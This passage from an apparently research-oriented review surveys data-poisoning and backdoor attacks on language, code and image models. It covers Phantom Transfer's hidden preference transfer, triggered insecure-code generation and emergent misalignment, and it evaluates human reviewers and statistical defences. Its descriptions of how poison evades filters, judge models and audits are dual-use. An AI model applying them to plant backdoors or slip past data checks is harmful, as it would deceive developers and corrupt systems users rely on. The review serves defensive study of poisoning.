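| Scripts to complete | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated for the study | 94.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Real scripts that handle similar tasks | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
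| Real scripts chosen at random | 46.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Success varied with the kind of flaw. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 95.2% of relevant real scripts with the trigger and 9.5% without it. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, was harder to plant, with rates of 35.3% and 1.1%. Telling the model to write secure code did not help, and the rate for unchecked input on the generated scripts stayed at 94.9%. The model got a little worse at programming in general, solving 80.0% of the problems on a standard test instead of 85.4%.

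The attack hides its trigger but leaves the security flaws visible in the training examples. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, both to choose vulnerable functions for training and to count those the model wrote. Anyone who ran CodeQL on the poisoned examples would have flagged the bad answers, and a competent code reviewer could find the same flaws by reading. But programmers who download the finished model never see its training data, so they can only check the code it suggests. Their choice of tool matters, because the researchers report that the attack still worked against another code scanner, CodeShield.

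Tone can also work as a trigger. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests in an emotional style, such as an angry one, without changing the task. When they poisoned 1% of the training data, or 364 requests in one test, the attack succeeded more than 98.25% of the time on the main models. No single word identifies the trigger, because people can express anger in many ways. But each poisoned request was paired with the attacker's chosen response instead of the real one, so a reviewer who compared the request with the response would see that they didn't match.

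All these attacks leave something wrong in the training examples, whether a false label, a flawed function or an answer to a different question. Someone who checks the answers carefully might find it.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning* how a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate strings of random numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers developed a preference for owls too.

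A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The input (0, 1) represents a question about owls, and the output for it measures the model's preference for owls. The input (1, 1) represents a task about numbers. The model outputs 1 for the owl question and 2 for the number task. The teacher is a copy of this model with w₂ raised to 1.5, so it outputs 1.5 for the owl question and 2.5 for the number task.

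The student starts as a fresh copy of the original model and is trained only on the number task, with the teacher's output of 2.5 as the right answer. The task depends equally on both weights, so training raises them by the same amount and stops when each reaches 1.25. The student's output for owls is now 1.25, so it has picked up half of the teacher's added preference for owls from data that never mentioned them.

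This works because the teacher and the student started out identical. If the student had started with weights of 2 and 0.8, its output for the number task would have been 2.8. Training would have lowered both weights by 0.15 to bring the output down to 2.5, and the student's liking for owls would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.65.

Real models have billions of weights, but the experiments fit this explanation. The trait passed between models that shared a starting point but almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore have needed a copy of the victim's base model. Strings of random numbers would also look odd in a dataset meant to teach a model to answer questions.

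### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) overcame both obstacles. It used ordinary questions and answers, and the preference passed between models from different companies.

The researchers started with Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 prompts, and a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave the teacher hidden instructions to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to show that love in its answers. Each prompt also asked for the shortest possible answer. For comparison, they made a clean dataset the same way but without the instruction about the target.

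Two filters then removed answers with visible traces of the target. The first discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns per target. For the UK, these included place names, famous people, foods and words such as "lovely" and "absolutely". In the second, another model rated each answer three times for any sign of favour towards the target, and the researchers kept only answers that scored zero every time. Thousands of short, correct answers remained. One defined an API as "a software intermediary", and another converted 15°C to 59°F.

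The researchers fine-tuned four student models on these datasets and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often the students named the target when Gemma-3 was the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
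| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |

Draganov and colleagues report that students trained on the poisoned data named the target 51% of the time on average across all 32 runs, including those with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. However, their individual results average 37% for that teacher and 44% overall. Students trained on the clean data named the target 0.25% of the time on average, and never more than 2%. GPT-4.1 could hardly pass on a liking for Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt that persona.

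The preference also transferred to other model families, though unevenly. After training on the Reagan dataset, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. In a wider test with smaller datasets and 30 public figures, the largest student became at least 10 percentage points more likely to name the target for 11 of the figures. The increase was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso, so an attacker who needs to promote one particular person can't count on the method working.

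The researchers also used it to change what a model claims about itself. After training on poisoned data, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training.

Different models do not start from the same weights, so the explanation for subliminal learning can't account for these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between the target and small choices of wording and framing from their initial training text. A teacher model with a preference for the UK might choose slightly different examples, and a student model with the same associations would learn the pattern. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more to choose from, worked much better than prompts with only a few good answers. But the researchers have not identified which features of the text carry the preference.

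In one experiment, researchers pushed a teacher model towards Catholicism by changing its internal activity directly instead of giving it instructions, and left its answers unfiltered. The answers were full of open references to God and faith, yet students trained on data made this way usually named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. Text that openly favours a target can evidently influence a student less than text with every mention of the target removed.

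Like *Phantom Transfer*, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes generating harmless-looking text with a biased model, filtering it and training student models on what remains. It argues that neither human inspectors nor safety filters would flag the samples.

### Defences that knew about the attack

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data before training, including one that removed 10% of the examples at random and served only as a comparison. They tested six of them on all four students and all four targets, using data from Gemma-3. Without any defence, the attack's average success rate on this data was 51%.

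| Treatment of the data | Average success rate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter, attack unknown | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter with the clean dataset for comparison | 52.8% |
| Judge model, attack unknown | 53.3% |
| Judge model with a full description of the attack | 47.7% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 35.9% |

The fully informed judge was told the target, the method and the kinds of hint to look for. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the examples, although all of them were poisoned. That is no better than chance, since a judge without this information flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset.

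In the UK dataset, the judge flagged an answer that gave tea and rain as two examples of liquids, and another that gave y = mx + c as an equation relating two variables. British schools write the equation of a straight line that way, while American schools usually write b instead of c, so the judge may have found a real trace of the teacher's instructions. But no sensible reviewer would reject a correct algebra answer for using c.

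Paraphrasing helped most, but it could change very little in answers this short. When the answer was the name of the person who wrote *Jane Eyre*, one paraphrase only added "By" in front. If the signal lies partly in what the teacher mentioned, rewording the answer does not remove that part.

The researchers tried the other five methods only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them look for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and with these the attacks still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the others still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. So the poisoned text contains a pattern that a classifier can partly learn, at least for some targets.

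These defences worked against other attacks. The word-frequency filter and the judge each caught every poisoned example in an older attack that relied on an odd trigger word. An informed judge also removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each of two attacks that encode the answer to a multiple-choice question in the wording of a harmless reply, and it flagged no clean examples. In those attacks, each poisoned example contains a code that the judge can look up. Nobody has found such a code in *Phantom Transfer*.

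### Audits of the trained models

A developer can also examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a third judges the conversation, to audit student models trained on the Reagan dataset. The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean one.

Simple questions worked better. The researchers asked the models about their favourite thing and their loyalties, and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every audit of the four poisoned models, but also in 30% of audits of the clean one. It identified a slanted preference in 60% of the audits of Gemma-3, 30% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo-2. A developer would have learned that the model was behaving strangely, but in most cases would not have learned that someone had trained it to favour Reagan.

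The researchers then built a version with a backdoor. They had a Reagan-loving model reword the prompts and a Catholicism-loving model write the answers, filtered out all mentions of both, and mixed the result with an equal amount of clean data. Student models trained on this mixture named Catholicism more often when a question about religion also mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning now raised suspicion in 80% of audits for Gemma-3, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. The judge never identified the backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

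The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned answers. A developer would not have the clean dataset for comparison, but such a large drop from the model's score before fine-tuning would give most developers a reason to recheck the data.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

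Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed that true and harmless statements can also do damage in combination. They fine-tuned a model on facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner's music. Although no single fact identified Hitler, the model connected them to him and took on his persona, even when answering unrelated questions.

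A reviewer who checks one fact at a time would pass them all, but someone who reads a few dozen together might well recognise the man, because the clues are ordinary facts with an ordinary meaning. When Draganov and colleagues described this attack to a judge model, it flagged every poisoned example and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the others. Distinctive tags on the poisoned answers may have made them easier to spot. In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, reading more examples or knowing the target hardly helped the judge.

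The Hitler experiment is part of wider research on "emergent misalignment", which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines as misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. In the original demonstration, also from 2025, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A reviewer could have found fault with that code, but researchers have since produced the effect with many kinds of data, some of it harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model with enough attempts can write training data that passes a safety screen and still makes another model misaligned.

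### How much poisoned text an attack needs

Every example in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets was poisoned unless stated otherwise, but Draganov and colleagues also tested the attack on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. They found that its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. Success also depended on the type of prompt. When the student was trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts, it named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for moderately open-ended prompts.

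Someone who can only slip a few items into a large collection therefore can't use this attack. It suits an attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset or controls the model that writes one. That position is realistic because developers often train on data written by other models. The experiments also covered only very short answers and attacks that changed the model's preferences and claims, rather than, say, the quality of its code. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test what other human reviewers would notice.

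In 2025, Souly and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about how many poisoned documents an attack needs. In their experiments, 250 remained enough as the training set grew, even though they made up a smaller share of it. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, which the model learned to produce whenever it saw the trigger. Unlike with clean-label poison, anyone who opened one of these documents would see that something was wrong.

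The difference in content probably explains much of the difference in numbers. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. In *Phantom Transfer*, the clean answers respond to the same sort of prompts as the poisoned ones, so training on each of them moves the student back towards normal behaviour. Draganov and colleagues note that a defender could weaken the attack by adding clean data, but would need a lot of it from a trustworthy source.

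Diluting poisoned data with clean data can also make the poison more effective. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean data that contrasts with it.

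## What people find when they inspect training data

Attackers design poisoned images and sentences to get past a careful reviewer. To test this, a few researchers have given people poisoned data and asked them to find the poisoned examples. The results depend mostly on what the attacker changed and what the reviewer could compare the data with.

### Forty-eight experts and 16 poisoned datasets

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and poisoned 10% of the images in each dataset, using a different attack for each one. Three experts inspected each dataset, and no expert saw more than one, so none could learn from an earlier attack. A web page showed each image with its label, and the expert decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

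| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images caught | Poisoned images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 1 | 91.67% | 8.33% |
| Label and image | 10 | about 89% | 10.8% |
| Image only (clean-label) | 5 | under 14% | over 86% |

The experts flagged nearly 14% of the poisoned images in clean-label attacks, which is barely better than chance. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, and guessing would have produced about the same rate for poisoned ones. Perhaps they saw a faint sign of tampering in a few pictures. The gap may also mean nothing, because the 9.13% is a single figure for all 16 attacks, and the experts who got the clean-label datasets may have been quicker to flag images than the others.

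The high detection rate for changed labels is less surprising, since labelling companies routinely check pictures against labels. But it comes from one attack and three people, who made 275 correct flags out of a possible 300.

### What a flag is worth

In a dataset of 1,000 images with 100 poisoned, a false positive rate of 9.13% means about 82 false alarms among the 900 clean images. The next table combines that number with the catch rates. It is approximate because it applies the pooled false positive rate to each kind of attack.

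| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of poison left after removing flagged images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 92 | 82 | 53% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 89 | 82 | 52% | 1.3% |
| Image only (clean-label) | 14 | 82 | 15% | 9.5% |

Discarding every flagged image would almost completely clean a dataset with false labels, but in a dataset with clean-label poison it would remove 82 good images and lower the share of poison only from 10% to 9.5%.

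Extra reviewers help only with the poison that one reviewer can already see. Suppose three experts inspect every image and the developer removes those that at least two flag. If the experts make mistakes independently, this would catch about 98 of 100 images with false labels and cut false alarms from 82 to about 21, but it would catch only about 5 of 100 clean-label poisoned images. Removing every image that any of the three flags would raise that to about 36, but it would also remove about 225 clean images.

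Reviewers who miss one poisoned image in ten can still miss too many, because some attacks need very few. In the *Narcissus* tests on CIFAR-10, 25 patched images with false labels were enough to create a backdoor that worked 88% of the time. An attacker would have to plant about 230 such images to get 25 past reviewers who miss 10.8%. The reviewers would flag over 200 of them and would probably notice that they all had the same patch. An attacker using clean-label images would need to plant only 29 to get 25 through.

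Real poison is also likely to be much rarer than 10%. *Narcissus* worked on Tiny ImageNet with 50 poisoned images among 100,000. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, reviewers would catch about 7 of the 50 and wrongly flag over 9,000 clean images, so they would have to recheck about 1,300 flags for each poisoned image they found. Even if the 50 images had false labels, they would have to recheck about 200.

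### With and without the original

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested how much it helps reviewers to have clean images for comparison. They collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students at three institutions. Each contained 20 images or pairs of images, drawn from six public datasets and 20 attacks. One group saw every image next to its original and decided whether the two looked identical. A second group first saw three clean images from the same dataset, and a third saw none. The second and third groups marked each image as benign or suspicious.

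The last column of the next table shows what share of the flags would be correct if 10% of the images were altered, as they were in the study of the 48 experts.

| What the students could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original of each image | 75.9% | 5.23% | 62% |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.46% | 36% |
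| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | 24% |

Liu and colleagues point out that students without any reference caught more altered images than students with three, and they reject the idea that reviewers are easier to fool when they don't know the dataset. But the students without a reference were mostly more suspicious of all the images, and they also flagged nearly twice as many clean ones.

Having the original matters most when the attacker changes the whole picture in a plausible way. One attack applied an Instagram filter, so the results looked like ordinary filtered photos. Students noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the image next to the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original.

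These catch rates are far higher than the 14% for clean-label images in the other study, but only two of the attacks here were clean-label. Half were designed to fool a finished model without changing its training data, and several others pasted a visible patch onto the picture, which students caught about 90% of the time. One of the clean-label attacks belongs to a group of three backdoors based on faint noise, which 70% to 80% of viewers noticed. The other belongs to a group that changes the whole picture, which viewers noticed 72.9% of the time when they saw the altered picture next to the original and about half the time when they didn't.

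The tasks also differed. The students judged only how pictures looked, in questionnaires where altered pictures were common (nine of ten pairs in the first group), and they saw the small images at four times their original size. A correct label does not by itself make poison invisible, and an attacker who needs a strong effect may have to make changes that a suspicious viewer can see.

The 48 experts worked only with CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels and often look odd even when unaltered. In the student study, participants wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of the clean ImageNet photographs, which are larger, under all three conditions. They wrongly flagged 48.8% of the clean images in a set of digits over coloured backgrounds when they had no reference. But noise and small patches were harder to see in the ImageNet photographs. Larger pictures would therefore probably reduce false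 alarms without helping reviewers find much more of the poison.

Liu and colleagues had first planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They paid $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. The answers were almost random, with workers calling about half of the pairs different whether the two images were identical or had nothing in common. Developers who buy review from crowd workers can't assume they will get results as good as those from trained labellers or computer science students.

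### Renamed variables in code

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience. The engineers learned what data poisoning and backdoors are, but not how these attacks worked. They searched for poison in three samples of 375 functions, taken from datasets in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. Each sample had a different trigger.

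| Trigger | Poisoned functions found | Average time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same piece of dead code (code that never runs) in every function | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Dead code that varied between functions | 88.89% | 67 minutes |
| Renamed variables, with different names in each function | 4.45% | 126 minutes |

In interviews afterwards, the engineers explained the difference. One was skimming the first sample when they recognized an exception-handling statement that had appeared three times, and they quickly found the rest with the code editor's search function. A second engineer found some of the varied snippets suspicious but had to read the code again to look for the others, because the renamed variables left nothing to search for. For the same reason, the first engineer ended up flagging whatever looked messy. Two of the three engineers thought the poison would be very difficult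 to find if it were rarer.

The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 97% for the renamed variables and defines it as the share of clean functions that the engineers wrongly flagged. That definition cannot be right, because the engineers would have flagged almost every clean function and almost no poisoned ones. The number makes sense as the share of flags that were wrong. In that case, about 3% of the flags were right, and since about 5% of the functions were poisoned, the engineers did no better than guessing.

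This attack was not clean-label, because every poisoned function also came with the same false name or description, something about loading data. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the engineers saw these labels. The engineers probably saw only the code, because the same wrong description on more than a dozen unrelated functions would have been much easier to spot than the variable names. The result therefore shows how well a trigger can be hidden in the input, but not whether a reviewer who also read the descriptions would catch the attack.

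Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *SABER* with three graduate students. The researchers poisoned a model that writes out the reasoning steps for a programming task, which a second model then turns into code. The trigger was a pair of emphasis marks around one ordinary word in the prompt. The poisoned answers reversed a comparison in the steps, so a request for the largest number in a list led to steps for finding the smallest. The students, who knew about data poisoning but not about this attack, identified 3.17% of the poisoned prompts. They identified 85.71% when the trigger was a meaningless word and 100% when that word appeared three times.

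Jin and colleagues describe no clean prompts in the test, so a false positive rate can't be calculated, and a student who flagged every prompt would have scored 100%. The low score for emphasis marks shows that the students didn't flag everything. The test is weak evidence about reviewers who check the answers, because anyone who worked through the steps would find that they give the smallest number when the prompt asked for the largest.

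### One sentence in a hundred

In the small audit by Xue and colleagues, two of six readers found the poisoned sentence, but the conditions favoured them. All six were doctoral students in machine learning who had read the paper and knew the film-review dataset. They had unlimited time and only 100 sentences to read. The poisoned sentence complained about someone's micromanagement, an unusual subject for a film review. The researchers warned the readers that the dataset naturally contains awkward sentences, but did not tell them whether any of the 100 was poisoned.

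But the students did not see the labels, so they could not notice that this complaint was marked "positive". Like the test with renamed variables, the audit measured whether people could spot poison from the input alone.

Two out of six is also compatible with a wide range of success rates, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 78%. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusions from the audit. For a proper test, they suggest hiding the surviving poisoned sentences among all 67,000 or so in the training set and asking annotators to clean the data as they normally would. This would also show how many good sentences the annotators threw away. Reading that many sentences would take a long time, which may be why researchers keep testing three or six people on a few hundred items.

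### Logos in plain view

Poison can escape notice even when it is visible. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, added a company logo to the training pictures of an image generator. They placed the logo where one might naturally appear, such as on a backpack, and matched it to the style of the picture. They did not change the captions, which still described the pictures correctly. A model fine-tuned on these pictures drew the logo even when the user's request did not mention it.

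The researchers showed evaluators 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and had them act as if they were choosing training data. The evaluators knew that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures, and they could give "manipulated or edited" as a reason for rejecting one. They seldom gave that reason for the altered pictures, but they easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted on at random. The account of the test does not give the number of evaluators, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is.

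All 25 altered pictures contained the same logo. The evaluators evidently saw it repeatedly without noticing the pattern, unlike the engineer who recognised a line of code the third time it appeared. The pattern may have been harder to notice because they looked at the pictures one at a time and because logos on backpacks are normal.

Repetition is the weak point of this attack, however. In one test, the logo appeared in 45% of generated pictures when every training picture contained it, and in 10.5% when a quarter of them did. An attacker who wants a strong effect therefore has to put the logo in many pictures, and then any page of twenty thumbnails will show it several times. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which did poorly on single pictures, could pick out the repeated logo when shown several pictures together and asked about the set. It then found the logo in further pictures.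 They give examples of this but no detection rate, and they did not run the same test with people.

### Reading a sample of a large dataset

In all these tests, the reviewers looked at every item. Nobody can do that with the text used to train a large language model, so reviewers have to read a sample. Suppose that a dataset contains 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient. Reviewers pick 10,000 documents at random and read them. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the reviewers read at least one is

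1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If they recognise only 14% of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.14)²⁵⁰ ≈ 3%

The 14% comes from experts looking at tiny photographs and is only an illustration here. The rate for documents could be much higher or lower. The 22% would apply to Souly and colleagues' documents, because reviewers would recognise nearly all of them by their gibberish. The lower figure is for an attacker who can get the same effect from well-disguised text.

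The next table extends the example to larger samples. The last column borrows the experts' false positive rate of 9.13% in the same way.

| Documents read | Chance of reading at least one poisoned document | Chance of catching one at 14% recognition | Clean documents wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 22% | 3% | about 900 |
| 100,000 | 92% | 30% | about 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 97% | about 91,000 |

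At a minute per document, one person working full time would take about eight years to read a million documents. Reviewers would then have to sort through about 91,000 false alarms to find three or four of the 250 poisoned documents.

Reading more examples would not help against *Phantom Transfer*, because a few dozen would already include some poisoned answers, and even a fully informed judge model could not identify them.

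These calculations assume that the attacker scatters the poison at random and that reviewers judge each document by itself. Reviewers at a company may also be able to see which site a document came from, who posted it and when. The people in these experiments had only the pictures, functions or sentences, so the results may understate what a reviewer with such records could find. If an attacker posted all 250 documents from one account, a reviewer who recognised one as poison could look up the rest, much as the engineers did once they knew which line of code to search for.

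## What statistical filters and model audits add to human inspection

A reviewer sees a picture and its label. A program can also examine the features that a trained model computes from the picture, and measure how the picture affects the model during training. A clean-label image may look ordinary, but it must affect the model in an unusual way or the attack would fail. Most filters look for that effect, so the developer first has to train a model on the suspect data.

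### Outliers among the features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned images that form a small, separate group within their class. Their filter needs the training set and an upper limit on how many examples could be poisoned. It trains a network on all the data and records the features of every image. For each class, it subtracts the average features and finds v, the direction in which the images vary most. Each image x then gets a score

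((R(x) − m) · v)²

where R(x) is the image's features and m is the class average. The filter removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the upper limit, and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose each image has two features. In one class, 95 clean images scatter around (0, 0), mostly within a distance of 1 or 2, and five poisoned images are at (12, 0). The average is (0.6, 0), and the images vary most along the first feature. A clean image at (1, 0) scores 0.16, while a poisoned one scores about 130. If the poisoned images were at (1, 0) instead, they would score no higher than many clean images, and the filter would miss them.

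Tran and colleagues proved that the filter works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the share of poison in the class. This threshold rises as poison becomes rarer, from about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison to about 35 at 0.5%. The researchers did not try to find the smallest sufficient gap, so the filter can work with smaller ones.

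On CIFAR-10, 250 mislabelled images with a trigger created a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. A statistical filter removed most, and often all, of these images, which brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The filter did not work on raw pixels because the poisoned images did not stand out enough there.

The filter did much worse on clean-label images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Each test had 800 images in the attacked class, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter was set to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The filter only had to search the attacked class, but it still failed because the poisoned images' features were mixed in with those of the clean ones. On text, Draganov and colleagues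 found that *Phantom Transfer* largely survived filters that look for outliers.

### Two clusters and a person to look at them

Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but groups the images instead of scoring each one. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the values in its last hidden layer and compressed them to a few dimensions. They then used a standard algorithm to split each class into two clusters.

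The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the class is clean, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether one cluster is much smaller than the other and how clearly the two are separated. A slower test is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and have it classify the images in that cluster. If most of the labels it gives differ from those in the training data, the images are probably poisoned.

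The developer can also look at a page of thumbnails from each cluster, or at an average of its images. In one test, the suspect "speed limit" cluster was clearly made up of stop signs with sticky notes on them. A reviewer could then judge these images all at a glance instead of having to find them one at a time.

Those tests used only poison with false labels, and more than 99% of the poisoned examples nearly always ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. With clean-label poison, thumbnails from the "dog" class would show dogs, and a model trained without those images might well classify them as dogs too. Clean and poisoned examples also may not form separate clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that their features overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

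### Tracing a mistake back to its training examples

If a model has already made a suspicious mistake, a developer can ask which training examples caused it. One way is to save copies of the model during training and, for each copy, compare two gradients. One is the gradient that a training example z produces, g(z), and the other is the gradient for the mistaken output t, g(t). The estimated influence of z on t is the sum over the saved copies of

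η g(z) · g(t)

where η is the size of the training step. The influence is large if training on z moved the weights in a direction that made the mistake more likely.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that this formula and similar ones overlook poison that the model has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The model then classified every new zero as an airplane. The zeros in the training set were obviously responsible, yet none of four existing methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

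The model was so confident about the zeros that their loss, and therefore their gradients, had become tiny. Suppose the mistake has the gradient (1, 0), a zero has (0.001, 0) and an unrelated airplane has (1, 3). The formula gives the zero an influence of 0.001 and the airplane 1, although the zero's gradient points in the same direction as the mistake's. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divided each gradient by its length, which raises the zero's score to 1 and lowers the airplane's to 0.32. With this change, the top five examples were consistently zeros.

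The corrected score is the cosine similarity that the gradient alignment attack is designed to maximize. An attacker can hide the alignment at the end of training, but the attack works only if the poisoned examples align with the target at some point, and copies of the model saved during training can reveal that alignment.

The researchers tested the method on a clean-label attack related to feature collision, with 50 poisoned images among 25,000. Given the misclassified image, the method identified most of the poisoned ones. A rival filter designed for this attack could also stop it, but removed up to 4.3% of the clean data on average. The method also found Wallace and colleagues' 50 poisoned film reviews almost perfectly.

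Influence tracing requires saved copies of the model and some idea of which output to investigate. Hammoudeh and Lowd partly automated the choice of output by checking a list of test items for any with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. They then removed those examples and retrained the model until its answer changed. But the targeted item has to be on the list. If an airport's scanner has been trained to overlook one suitcase, the airport will not have a scan of that suitcase until it arrives. A backdoor is also hard to trace until someone has a picture that contains the trigger. Influence tracing is therefore most useful after an incident, when the developer knows what went wrong. It also works best when a few examples caused most of the damage, so it would probably be less useful against an attack like *Phantom Transfer*, which spreads its effect over thousands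 of examples.

### How clean a reference set has to be

Many other defences need a small reference set of clean examples. If all the data comes from outside, someone usually has to select this set by hand. Zeng and colleagues tested five of these defences with imperfect sets. One was the detector that a single poisoned image disabled. The next table shows the other four.

| Defence | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
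| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
| MNTD, which recognises backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score 99.92 (guessing scores 50) | 62.78 |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy 91.18% | 81.84% |

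Zeng and colleagues conclude that less than 1% of poison in a reference set can ruin a defence. Only I-BAU failed below 1%, at 0.8%, but two other defences failed or weakened badly at 1%. All these tests used poison with false labels, the kind that people catch best. At the error rates of the 48 experts, people who selected a reference set from data with 10% poison would end up with a set containing about 1% poison if the poison had false labels, and 9.5% if the labels were correct. Both figures exceed the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed, so careful human selection would not be good enough for that defence.

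### META-SIFT

The same researchers designed META-SIFT to choose the reference set automatically. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones, so META-SIFT looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. It assumes that the larger part is clean.

Trying every possible division would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. Images with higher weights count more in training and less in the test. META-SIFT first trains a classifier for one pass over all the data, with every weight set to 1. In a second pass, it alternates between updating the classifier and updating a small network that sets each image's weight from its loss.

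The program repeats this five times from different random starting points. It then crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images at random, and averages the weights that the five runs give to each image. The images with the highest weights in each class become the reference set.

In one test, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and used several methods to select the 100 dog pictures most likely to be clean. The table shows how many of each method's 100 pictures were poisoned, rounded to whole numbers.

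| How the images were selected | Turner and colleagues' attack | *Narcissus* | Feature collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest spectral scores | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Influence of each image on its own loss | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Closeness to a typical dog reconstructed from the model | 8 | 100 | 27 |
| META-SIFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

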